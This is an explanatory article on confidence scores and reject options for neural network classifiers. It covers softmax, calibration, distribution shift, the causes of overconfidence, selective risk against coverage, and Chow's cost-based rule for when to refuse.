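# Trustworthiness scores for neural network classifiers, and the case for a reject option

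## What is missing when a classifier must always name a class?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph of a mole as one of eight skin diseases. Many classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (weights) that training adjusts using labelled examples. A standard neural network classifier returns a class for every input of the right size, even if the input is a badly blurred photograph or shows something that belongs to none of the listed classes.

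A trustworthiness score is a number meant to be higher when a classifier's prediction is more likely to be right. An operator can use it to let the classifier handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers call the ability to return no class a reject option. The idea is older than deep networks. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work on it by Chow and by Hellman from 1970.

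### From an input to a class

An image classifier might sort photographs into three classes, cat, chicken and dog. The network receives a photograph as a list of pixel values. Its early layers turn those values into features, which are numbers that vary with edges, textures, shapes and other patterns that help separate the classes. The last layer has one set of weights for each class. For each class, it multiplies every feature by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is one raw number per class, called a logit.

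A logit can be negative or far above one, so it cannot serve as a probability. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With n classes, the probability for class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where z₁ to zₙ are the logits. The classifier then returns the class with the largest probability. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the largest logit always wins. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, points out, a programmer who wants only the winning class can skip the exponentials altogether.

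Suppose the logits for cat, chicken and dog are (2, 1, 0). Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11, to give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns "cat". The largest output, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline for a trustworthiness score.

Now suppose the logits are (-8, -9, -10). Their exponentials are roughly 0.00034, 0.00012 and 0.00005, but dividing each by their sum again gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels, so the softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. A difference of 1 always makes one class e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the other.

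The first set of logits may indicate fair evidence for a cat, and the second weak evidence for every class. Training does not guarantee this, because the usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the softmax probabilities and not on the overall level of the logits. If that level does carry information, softmax discards it.

A classifier may need to refuse an input for two different reasons, which Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the classes overlap. For example, a blurred photograph might be 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, and more training data will not remove that overlap. A novel input is too unlike the training examples for the model to have a basis for an answer. Softmax can express the shirt's ambiguity by outputting 0.6 and 0.4, but it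 has no natural way to express the novelty of a photograph of an umbrella, because the probabilities must still sum to one over the garments on the list. They might come out nearly equal, which would be a useful warning, but nothing in the arithmetic makes them do so.

### Adding a "none of these"

The obvious repair is to add the missing option. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning about choosing between apples and oranges does this with a default option, "neither", whose logit stays fixed at 0. The same trick on the two sets of logits above gives very different results:

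| Logits for cat, chicken, dog | Softmax over three classes | Softmax with "none" fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, none 0.08 |
| (-8, -9, -10) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | all three below 0.001, none above 0.999 |

When the logits are compared with a fixed point, their absolute level matters. A developer must therefore include the extra option during training rather than add it to a finished network, whose logits were not trained to lie at any particular distance from 0. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes designs of this sort, in which the developer appends an extra class, trains the whole model with it, and treats an input as refused when the extra class has the highest score.

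Even then, the network needs something to learn from to recognize when the extra class applies. For a public contest on skin images, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) supplied 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories. It announced that the test would include a ninth category, "None of the others", but supplied no training images for it. By the count in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, the ninth category made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter.

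Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the median share of ninth-category images labelled correctly was 1% across all submissions. The 25 best algorithms put 47.1% of these images into a malignant category, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies. On a smaller set of images that 18 dermatologists also rated, the algorithms got 6% of the ninth category right and the dermatologists, who also did poorly, got 26%. The algorithms beat the dermatologists in most of the categories that had training images. Every team knew to expect the ninth category, and the output had a place for it, but that helped very little.

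### Why accuracy does not settle a single case

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. If accuracy is 95%, about 50 answers will be wrong on 1,000 inputs like those in the test. A doctor looking at one answer wants to know whether it is one of those 50, and the accuracy figure doesn't show that.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between kinds of input. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on every kind of input has the same accuracy as one that is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the inputs and 59% of the time on the rest. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a small network to 88% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of clothing pictures with ten classes. The network labelled 965 of 1,000 trousers correctly but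 only 645 of 1,000 shirts. A breakdown by class is more informative than one overall number, but it is of limited use on a new picture, because the user does not know the picture's true class.

Scholz and colleagues also point out, in discussing safety, that the error rate follows directly from the accuracy only if the system must make a prediction in every case. If the system can refuse to predict, the same network can have many error rates, depending on which predictions the system accepts. In a car or a factory, the system then has to either act on each prediction or switch to a fallback that engineers have already verified.

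### The selective classifier

The standard formal object here is the selective classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a pair (f, g): f is an ordinary classifier, and g is a function that returns 1 when the system should answer and 0 when it should refuse. In practice g is mostly a score κ together with a threshold τ (the Greek letters kappa and tau):

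- if κ(x) ≥ τ, return the class f(x);
- if κ(x) < τ, return no class.

Hasan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on refusal in neural networks and found that most add the score and threshold after training, without changing the classifier. The simplest choice of κ is the MSP. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) calls this rule softmax response and describes it as the first selective classification method for deep networks. In the cat example, the classifier answers at a threshold of 0.6 but refuses at 0.7. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (-8, -9, -10) both have an MSP of 0.67, so they are accepted or rejected together at any threshold.

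Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the earlier example, the classifier answered all 1,000 inputs and made 50 errors, an error rate of 5%. If at some threshold it answers only 800 of them and gets 10 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 10 out of 800, or 1.25%. Refusing the other 200 inputs avoids 40 errors, but the classifier would have answered 160 of those inputs correctly.

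In the clothing experiment, Scholz and colleagues trained a second network to flag pictures on which the first one tended to give the true class too low a probability (below about 0.9), and refused to classify whatever it flagged. From their printed counts, coverage was about 63%, and selective risk fell from 12% to about 3%. The refusals were spread very unevenly across the classes. The system still named a class for about 950 of the 1,000 trousers, but for only 227 of the 1,000 shirts and 111 of the 1,000 coats, so it would be of little use for sorting coats.

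Refusing at random would also reduce the number of wrong answers, because there would be fewer answers, but on average it would not change the selective risk. A score is useful only to the extent that refusing low-scoring inputs lowers that risk.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and with a good score it also lowers the selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point along this trade-off. The first sets a maximum selective risk and seeks the greatest coverage, while the second sets a minimum coverage and seeks the smallest selective risk. A hospital with a strict error limit would tend to choose the first. A team that can review only 200 refused cases a day has to use the second. The best point overall depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal.

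### Calibration and ranking

A score can be useful in two separate ways, through calibration and through ranking. It is calibrated if its values match how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the predictions scored at 0.8 are correct. It ranks predictions perfectly if every correct prediction scores higher than every incorrect one.

Scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking predictions, or the reverse. If a classifier with 95% accuracy gives every prediction a score of 0.95, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate right predictions from wrong ones because they all have the same score. A classifier could instead give 0.60 to every right prediction and 0.59 to every wrong one. Those scores are badly off as probabilities, but they rank the predictions perfectly, so a threshold of 0.595 would remove every error and keep every correct answer.

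Setting a threshold by trial on labelled data therefore requires only the ranking, but a person weighing a score of 0.8 against the risk of surgery needs calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes modern networks as generally very accurate but often overconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities are higher than the true frequencies. A classifier can also refuse some inputs specifically so that its remaining answers are better calibrated. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) measures the calibration of the remaining answers at each level of coverage, whereas most work measures their error rate.

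### When the data change

Coverage, selective risk and calibration are all averages over inputs. A developer measures them on test data and hopes they hold in use. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, can make those measurements unreliable in at least three ways.

The classes may stay the same while their appearance changes, as when a clinic buys a new camera and the same diseases appear with different colours and lighting. The usual textbook term for this is covariate shift. For the skin contest, Combalia and colleagues report a median accuracy (averaged over the classes) of 0.68 on images from Vienna and 0.49 on images from Barcelona, even with the untrained diseases left out. This gap is only a rough indication of the size of the effect, because both hospitals had also supplied training images and the Barcelona set was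 meant to be closer to hard clinical practice.

Class frequencies may change while each class looks the same as before. University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift*, a set of course notes, calls this label shift. For example, a disease can become rarer without its symptoms changing. This can greatly change the correct probability for an image. Suppose half of the training images show a disease, and a calibrated network gives one image a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In a screening programme where only one person in ten has the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for the same image should then be 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, but the network still outputs 0.8.

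New classes may also appear, like the umbrella among the garments or the ninth category of skin disease. Inputs of this sort are the plainest case of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Here every possible answer is wrong, and refusing is the only correct response open to the system. (Textbooks list further kinds. In concept shift, for instance, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* has the definitions of the labels themselves change.)

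### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers do not use the terms "trust" and "trustworthiness" consistently. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two. Trust is one party's subjective estimate of how likely another is to behave as wished, and it varies with a person's skills and experience. Trustworthiness is a property that someone can demonstrate by checking behaviour against an established reference for what is correct. A radiologist may trust a system that makes frequent mistakes, or distrust one that makes almost none, but neither attitude changes the system's error rate.

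Ghobrial and colleagues also acknowledge that showing a prediction is correct requires the true answer, which a system in use does not have. A score therefore has to rely on information available at that moment, such as the network's own probabilities, similar training examples, or visible parts of the object. Ghobrial and colleagues' method, for example, looks for a face, a palm and legs before it accepts that a detector has found a person. Testing whether any of these substitutes tracks errors requires labelled data, and the results apply to new data only to the extent that it resembles the test data.

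## Why can a network be sure of a wrong answer?

The most readily available score is the network's own top probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A network is "sure" only in the sense that its MSP is close to 1. When a wrong answer has an MSP that high, the score is useless as a warning, because the answer will pass almost any threshold. Several mechanisms can produce a high MSP for a wrong answer, and they differ in whether the network's output shows any sign of the problem.

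### Training keeps rewarding larger logits

The cross-entropy loss on one training example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1, which softmax never outputs for finite logits. Even an example that the network already labels correctly therefore leaves some loss to remove, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor removes some of it. For the logits (2, 1, 0) for cat, chicken and dog, this gives:

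| Logits multiplied by | Probability of "cat" | Loss if the photograph shows a cat | Loss if it shows a chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

The network predicts "cat" in every row. As long as it mislabels some training examples, the losses in the last column limit how large the logits grow. Once it labels every training example correctly, nothing in the loss limits that growth.

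*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers trained with gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. It proves that if some setting of the weights labels all the training data correctly, the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only doubles them. Meanwhile, the boundary between the classes settles as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so accuracy on new data can keep improving.

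They also trained a convolutional network (a common design for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network's remaining mistakes came with far more extreme probabilities. If mistakes account for nearly all of the final loss, the network gave the true class of a typical misclassified image a probability of around two in a million.

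The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that growing margins help explain extreme confidence but do not by themselves imply poorer calibration. Answers given with 0.999 confidence are perfectly calibrated if 99.9% of them are right. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.9996 for a pretrained network on a 200-class task. It calls this overconfidence, but the medians alone don't show how often the answers were wrong.

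The choice of loss seems to strongly affect the size of the logits. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found them about 15 times larger after training with cross-entropy than with a squared-error loss. Developers can also keep cross-entropy and limit the logits' growth by penalizing large weights or by label smoothing, which lowers the true class's target slightly below 1. With three classes and a typical smoothing strength of 0.05, the targets become 0.967 for the true class and 0.017 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit is about 4.1 above each of the others, and a larger gap increases the loss.

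A developer can detect this mechanism by testing the network on labelled data it did not train on, where its stated probabilities will exceed the observed frequencies. The mechanism does little harm to the ranking of predictions by confidence. With two classes, multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves that ranking unchanged, since a larger logit difference always means a larger top probability. Temperature scaling reverses the multiplication by dividing all the logits by a suitable constant.

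### Far from the data, the logits grow along a line

Most image classifiers use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, drew out what this implies for inputs unlike anything in training. Their argument goes as follows:

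1. Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards along a straight ray.
2. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it. It must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + cₖ, where the slope sₖ and the constant cₖ no longer change.
4. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

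Suppose the slopes are (2, 1, 0) and the constants are zero. At α = 1 the top probability is 0.67. At α = 5 the logits are (10, 5, 0) and the top probability is 0.99. The input has the same pattern at five times the strength, so it contains no new evidence about the class.

The theorem applies to piecewise linear networks, which include those built from the usual convolutional, pooling and residual layers. It requires that no linear region give two classes identical weights, a case Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except for rays on which two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Raw measurements can come close to meeting this condition, as when a sensor reports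 in the wrong unit and every value is a thousand times too large.

Hein and colleagues therefore tested images separately. They took random noise and scaled it up until a network's top probability reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs had values outside the range allowed for images. When the researchers forced those values back into range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a top probability above 95% on each of the four networks they tried.

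No threshold on the MSP can catch these inputs, because their MSP is as high as that of an easy training image. Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, since the probability still tends to 1 a little further out. Far enough along the ray, the raw logits become larger than any that real images produce, which could in principle identify the input, but softmax discards that information. The MSP is also very high well before the logits get that large, since a top probability of 99.9% requires a smaller logit lead than the median CIFAR-10 image had in the *ADS-C* measurements.

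The overconfidence comes from the architecture, not from softmax. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability far from its stored training points, because its logits depend on the distance to those points and fade to zero far from all of them. They also retrained ReLU networks to output equal probabilities on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average top probability on ordinary noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. Scaling up an input could still produce high confidence, but the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, the average top probability was 0.76 both before and after retraining.

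### An unknown object can share the features of a known one

Those CIFAR-100 photographs are ordinary pictures of objects outside the training classes, and they are not far from the training data in the sense of the theorem. A classifier learns features that separate its classes from one another, and an object of an unknown class can have those features too. For example, the features that distinguish cats from chickens and dogs in the training photographs may also appear in a photograph of a lynx.

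*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was an early demonstration that a network can be sure of a wrong answer. It used artificial evolution, in which a program made random changes to a population of images and, for each class, kept the image to which the network had so far given the highest probability. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images for every digit that looked nothing like digits but received a probability of at least 99.99%.

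They then tested AlexNet, a well-known network of the time trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The result depended on how the program built its images. When it changed pixels one by one, the median top probability was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When it drew regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, close to the figure for real photographs.

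Many of these "fooling images" contained some part of the object they were classified as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The program only had to produce the features that set the class apart, not the whole object. It often repeated a feature many times, and removing the extra copies usually lowered the probability the network gave the class a little. A second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, put about 64% of the ImageNet fooling images in the same class as the first, so the features were not specific to one network.

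Nguyen and colleagues also tried the obvious fix of adding a class for fooling images. This failed for the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, possibly because the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. These networks are very old for the field, and evolved images don't turn up in ordinary use. The experiment is of historical interest mainly because it showed how little of an object an image may need to contain for a classifier to label it as that object.

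Natural inputs show a milder version. Hein and colleagues gave their digit network several kinds of image that were not digits. The average top probability was 0.49 for grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.65 for clothing and 0.82 for handwritten letters, against 0.99 for real digits. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 12% of the clothing and 37% of the letters. Confidence rose as the images came to look more like digits, which is what one would expect if shared features drive it. (Some letters, such as O, really are the same shape as a digit.)

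The softmax output can reveal an unknown class only by luck. If an object from an unknown class mixes the features of several known classes, the probabilities may come out nearly equal, and a threshold will reject it. If it has the features of just one known class, the output is the same as for a genuine member of that class. Softmax estimates p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, but not p(x), which measures how usual the input itself is. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that models of p(x) might be harder to fool, but Hein and colleagues cite later work in which such models also gave high values to images from outside their training classes.

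### The class frequencies change

A network can also go wrong on inputs that look exactly like its training data. The screening example earlier showed that a correct probability becomes too high when the disease becomes rarer. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If π is the share of positive cases, the probability that an input x is positive is

P(positive | x) = P(x | positive)·π / [P(x | positive)·π + P(x | negative)·(1 − π)]

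Dividing this by the corresponding formula for "negative" leaves a simpler relation between odds:

odds after seeing x = [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The likelihood ratio depends only on what positive and negative cases look like, and the odds before the result depend only on how common they are. Suppose that when half of all cases are positive, a positive result means a 0.90 probability that the case is positive. The odds are 1 before the result and 0.90/0.10, or 9, after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If only 5% of cases are positive, the odds before the result are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The likelihood ratio is still 9, so the odds after the result are 9/19. That is a probability of 9/28, or about 0.32, which means about two in three positive results are wrong.

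Suppose a test flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. Among 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it flags 900 positives and 100 negatives, so 90% of the flags are correct. Among 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, it flags 90 positives and 190 negatives, so only 32% of the flags are correct.

This mechanism can damage the ranking as well as the calibration. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives answers "positive" for one input with an MSP of 0.90 and "negative" for another with an MSP of 0.60. After the change to 5% positives, the "positive" is right with probability 0.32 and the "negative" with probability 0.97. An MSP threshold of 0.8 would therefore keep the less reliable answer and reject the other.

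An operator can detect the change from a long run of outputs, but not from a single one, because the network still gives the same output for the same image. In the example with counts, the share of people whom the test flags drops from 50% to 14%. If only the frequencies have changed, that share must equal 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π), where π is the new frequency, and solving for π gives 5%. The operator can then correct every probability with the odds formula. In practice, several things often change at once, and the calculation becomes less accurate. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight image tasks. Class frequencies change in four of them, including tasks with chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, and in all four the images or the population change too.

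### Some inputs have no certain answer

Even a classifier that gave the true probability of every class for every input would make mistakes. For pictures like the earlier blurred garment (60% shirt, 40% T-shirt), the best answer is "shirt", and it is wrong 40% of the time. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is one minus the largest true class probability, averaged over all inputs. If a tenth of pictures are as ambiguous as this one and the rest are perfectly clear, the lowest possible error rate is 4%.

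This is the easiest case for the network's own output, because softmax can express such a split, and a network with the right probabilities would be unsure exactly where it should be. Trained networks often fall short of this because each ambiguous picture in the training data usually comes with a single label, as if that label were certain. Hasan and colleagues note that deep networks can memorize an entire dataset, and even fit random noise. If a network has memorized the label "shirt" for one blurred picture and "T-shirt" for another, it has separated its training data, and the growth of the logits can then push the probability of each memorized label towards 1.

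Recorded labels can also make overconfidence hard to detect. If three of five annotators call a picture a shirt, the dataset normally records only "shirt". A network that outputs 1.0 for "shirt" on many such pictures looks perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels, but it is overconfident by 40 percentage points compared with the annotators' judgements. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods all assume one certain label for each input. It also cites an experiment in which training on individual annotators' judgements gave better calibration than training on the combined label. Individual judgements cost more to collect, and most datasets lack them.

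### Are current classifiers still overconfident?

Recent evidence on whether large pretrained classifiers are overconfident is much more mixed than many papers suggest. These papers still repeat as a general fact that modern networks are overconfident, a view established by Guo and colleagues' measurements in 2017. Most of the recent evidence uses the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

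*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six image classifiers on ImageNet. The three newer ones, which had extensive pretraining, were underconfident, meaning their answers were right more often than their probabilities implied. The newer ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038), and its error was toward underconfidence.

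On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Part of the newer models' apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling, since they started out underconfident and the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence, but did not test them. Label smoothing could explain it, because it removes the reward for ever larger logits, but nobody has isolated its effect here.

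Pretraining seems to improve calibration in general. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and found that, on both ordinary and shifted images, classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch.

This good calibration does not always carry over to specialized tasks. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error, in both newer and older designs. They take this to mean that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the architecture.

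In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a sharper loss of calibration on satellite and aerial images. They kept 16 image encoders fixed, nearly all of them pretrained, and trained only a small final layer. On two datasets of clear colour images, calibration was excellent, with an average ECE of 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for general ones. Under heavy simulated cloud, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.25 because the classifiers were overconfident. The specialized encoders did worse even though cloud is a common problem in their field. Their features changed less as the cloud thickened, but lost just as much of the information the task needed. When features hardly change as the evidence disappears, the classifier's confidence tends to stay the same.

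The cautious pattern does not appear in recent models that answer questions about images in free text. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on medical images. All were overconfident in every condition, and larger models were no better. These models do not choose from a fixed list of classes, so they are only loosely comparable with ConvNeXt. Still, a developer who adopts a large pretrained model has to check its probabilities on labelled data from the intended use, because they may or may not be too high.

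## When is refusing better than answering?

Whether to refuse depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. Chow (1957) analyzed this tradeoff for machines that read printed characters, where worn print and electrical noise distort the signals. Chow assigned a cost to each kind of outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Researchers call the result Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits the cost-based approach to Chow's later paper, from 1970.

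### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and d for a refusal, where d is between 0 and 1. Highleyman (1962) describes a similar set-up, in which the penalty for a refusal is higher than for a right answer and lower than for an error. Let p be the probability that the classifier's answer for a given input is right.

1. An answer costs 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
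2. A refusal always costs d.
3. Answering is at least as cheap as refusing when 1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.

The best class to name is the most probable one, because it minimizes 1 − p. The rule therefore only compares the largest class probability with a threshold of 1 − d.

If the costs come in money or hours, only their ratio matters. Suppose an error costs 100 and sending the case to a reviewer costs 5. Then d is 5/100 and the threshold is 0.95. A case with p = 0.90 should go to the reviewer, because answering has an expected cost of 10 and the review costs 5. (The 5 has to include the cost of any mistakes the reviewer makes.)

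A reject option is pointless if refusing always has a higher expected loss than answering. With two classes, the largest probability is at least 0.5, so if an error has a loss of 1, the expected loss from answering is at most 0.5. The classifier should therefore always answer if the loss from a refusal, d, is more than 0.5. With n classes, it should always answer if d is more than 1 − 1/n.

Some errors are worse than others. In the general form that Franc and colleagues give, the classifier computes the expected loss of naming each class and picks the class with the lowest, unless refusing has a lower loss still. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed melanoma, 10 for a needless biopsy and 5 for a review. If p is now the probability of melanoma, the expected loss is 100p for answering "benign" and 10(1 − p) for answering "melanoma". Both exceed 5 when p lies between 0.05 and 0.5. A mole that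 is 92% likely to be benign should therefore go to a reviewer, but one that is 60% likely to be a melanoma should be classified as melanoma without review. A single threshold on the MSP would get at least one of these cases wrong, because the mole that needs review has the higher MSP.

### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decision only if p is the true probability. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 5, and that a network outputs 0.97 for an answer whose true probability of being right is 0.80. The output is above the threshold of 0.95, so the system answers. The expected cost of answering is 20, four times the cost of a review.

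With these losses, underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. If the network outputs 0.90 and the true probability is 0.99, the system refuses and incurs a loss of 5, when answering would have incurred a loss of 1 on average. A needless refusal adds at most 5 to the expected loss, while an answer that should have been a refusal can add up to 95.

A developer can partly compensate for a network's overconfidence by raising the threshold. Suppose answering is better than refusing only when the answer is at least 95% likely to be right. If labelled data show that answers with an MSP of about 0.99 are right 95% of the time, and that answers with lower MSPs are less reliable, then the threshold should be 0.99. This works as long as correct predictions tend to have higher MSPs than wrong ones.

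*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which helps when a network is more overconfident about some classes than others. Suppose predictions with an MSP of 0.97 are correct 99% of the time for trousers but 80% of the time for shirts. A single threshold would accept both or refuse both, while separate thresholds let the system accept the trousers predictions and refuse the shirt predictions. However, the developer needs enough labelled examples of every class to set its threshold.

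### Overlapping classes and new inputs

The p in Chow's rule is the probability that an answer is right. Softmax estimates something narrower: the probability of each class on the assumption that the input belongs to one of the listed classes. If u is the probability that the input belongs to none of them, then

P(answer is right) = (1 − u) × P(answer is right, given that the input belongs to a listed class)

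When u is zero, the two probabilities are the same, and a threshold on the MSP can catch ambiguous inputs such as the blurred garment. Suppose instead that the network outputs 0.97 for "shirt", but half the inputs that look like this one show things that aren't on the list. The answer is right with probability 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485, so its expected cost is 51.5. Under Chow's rule, the network should refuse, but a threshold on the MSP lets the answer through. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the 0.97 contains no information about u.

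To calculate u with Bayes' rule, a developer would need to know how common unlisted objects are and how often they look like this input. Nobody can know this for classes they haven't thought of. Novelty rejectors instead measure how different an input is from the training examples, and refuse it if the difference is large. This doesn't catch inputs that are ambiguous because two classes overlap. The blurred garment may resemble hundreds of training pictures, 60% of them labeled "shirt" and 40% "T-shirt".

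Hendrickx and colleagues also count it as ambiguity when the model is too simple for the true boundary between the classes. A model that can only draw straight lines will make mistakes along a curved boundary however much data it gets. A probability threshold is less dependable here than when the classes truly overlap, because the model can place an input well inside the wrong class and give it a high probability. Novel inputs can come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the data and deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier.

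These differences affect where the rejector goes. A separate filter in front of the classifier uses only the input, so it works with any classifier and saves computation on rejected inputs, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that developers typically use it only for novelty. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can also detect ambiguity, although its quality depends on the score it uses. A system that must handle both novelty and ambiguity can run the filter first and then apply a probability threshold to the inputs that pass.

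### Targets instead of costs

Errors and refusals often can't be measured on the same scale, for instance when an error harms a patient and a refusal uses up a radiologist's time. Operators then set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as assigning numerical penalties to errors and refusals. The classifier answers when the expected loss on an input is below a threshold, refuses when it is above, and if necessary chooses at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

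At any given coverage, a system has the lowest error rate if it answers the most reliable inputs first. Suppose it answers an input with a 20% chance of error and refuses an equally common one with a 10% chance. Refusing the first and answering the second would lower the error rate without changing coverage. The best system is one where no such swap remains.

Consider 1,000 inputs whose true probabilities are known:

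| Inputs | Probability of a right answer | Expected errors if all are answered |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.99 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 60 |

With a maximum selective risk of 2%, the system can answer the first 800 inputs, with 16 expected errors. These include 200 inputs with a 5% error rate, which it can answer because the 600 easier ones bring the average down. An operator would be wrong to read the 2% as a limit for each patient.

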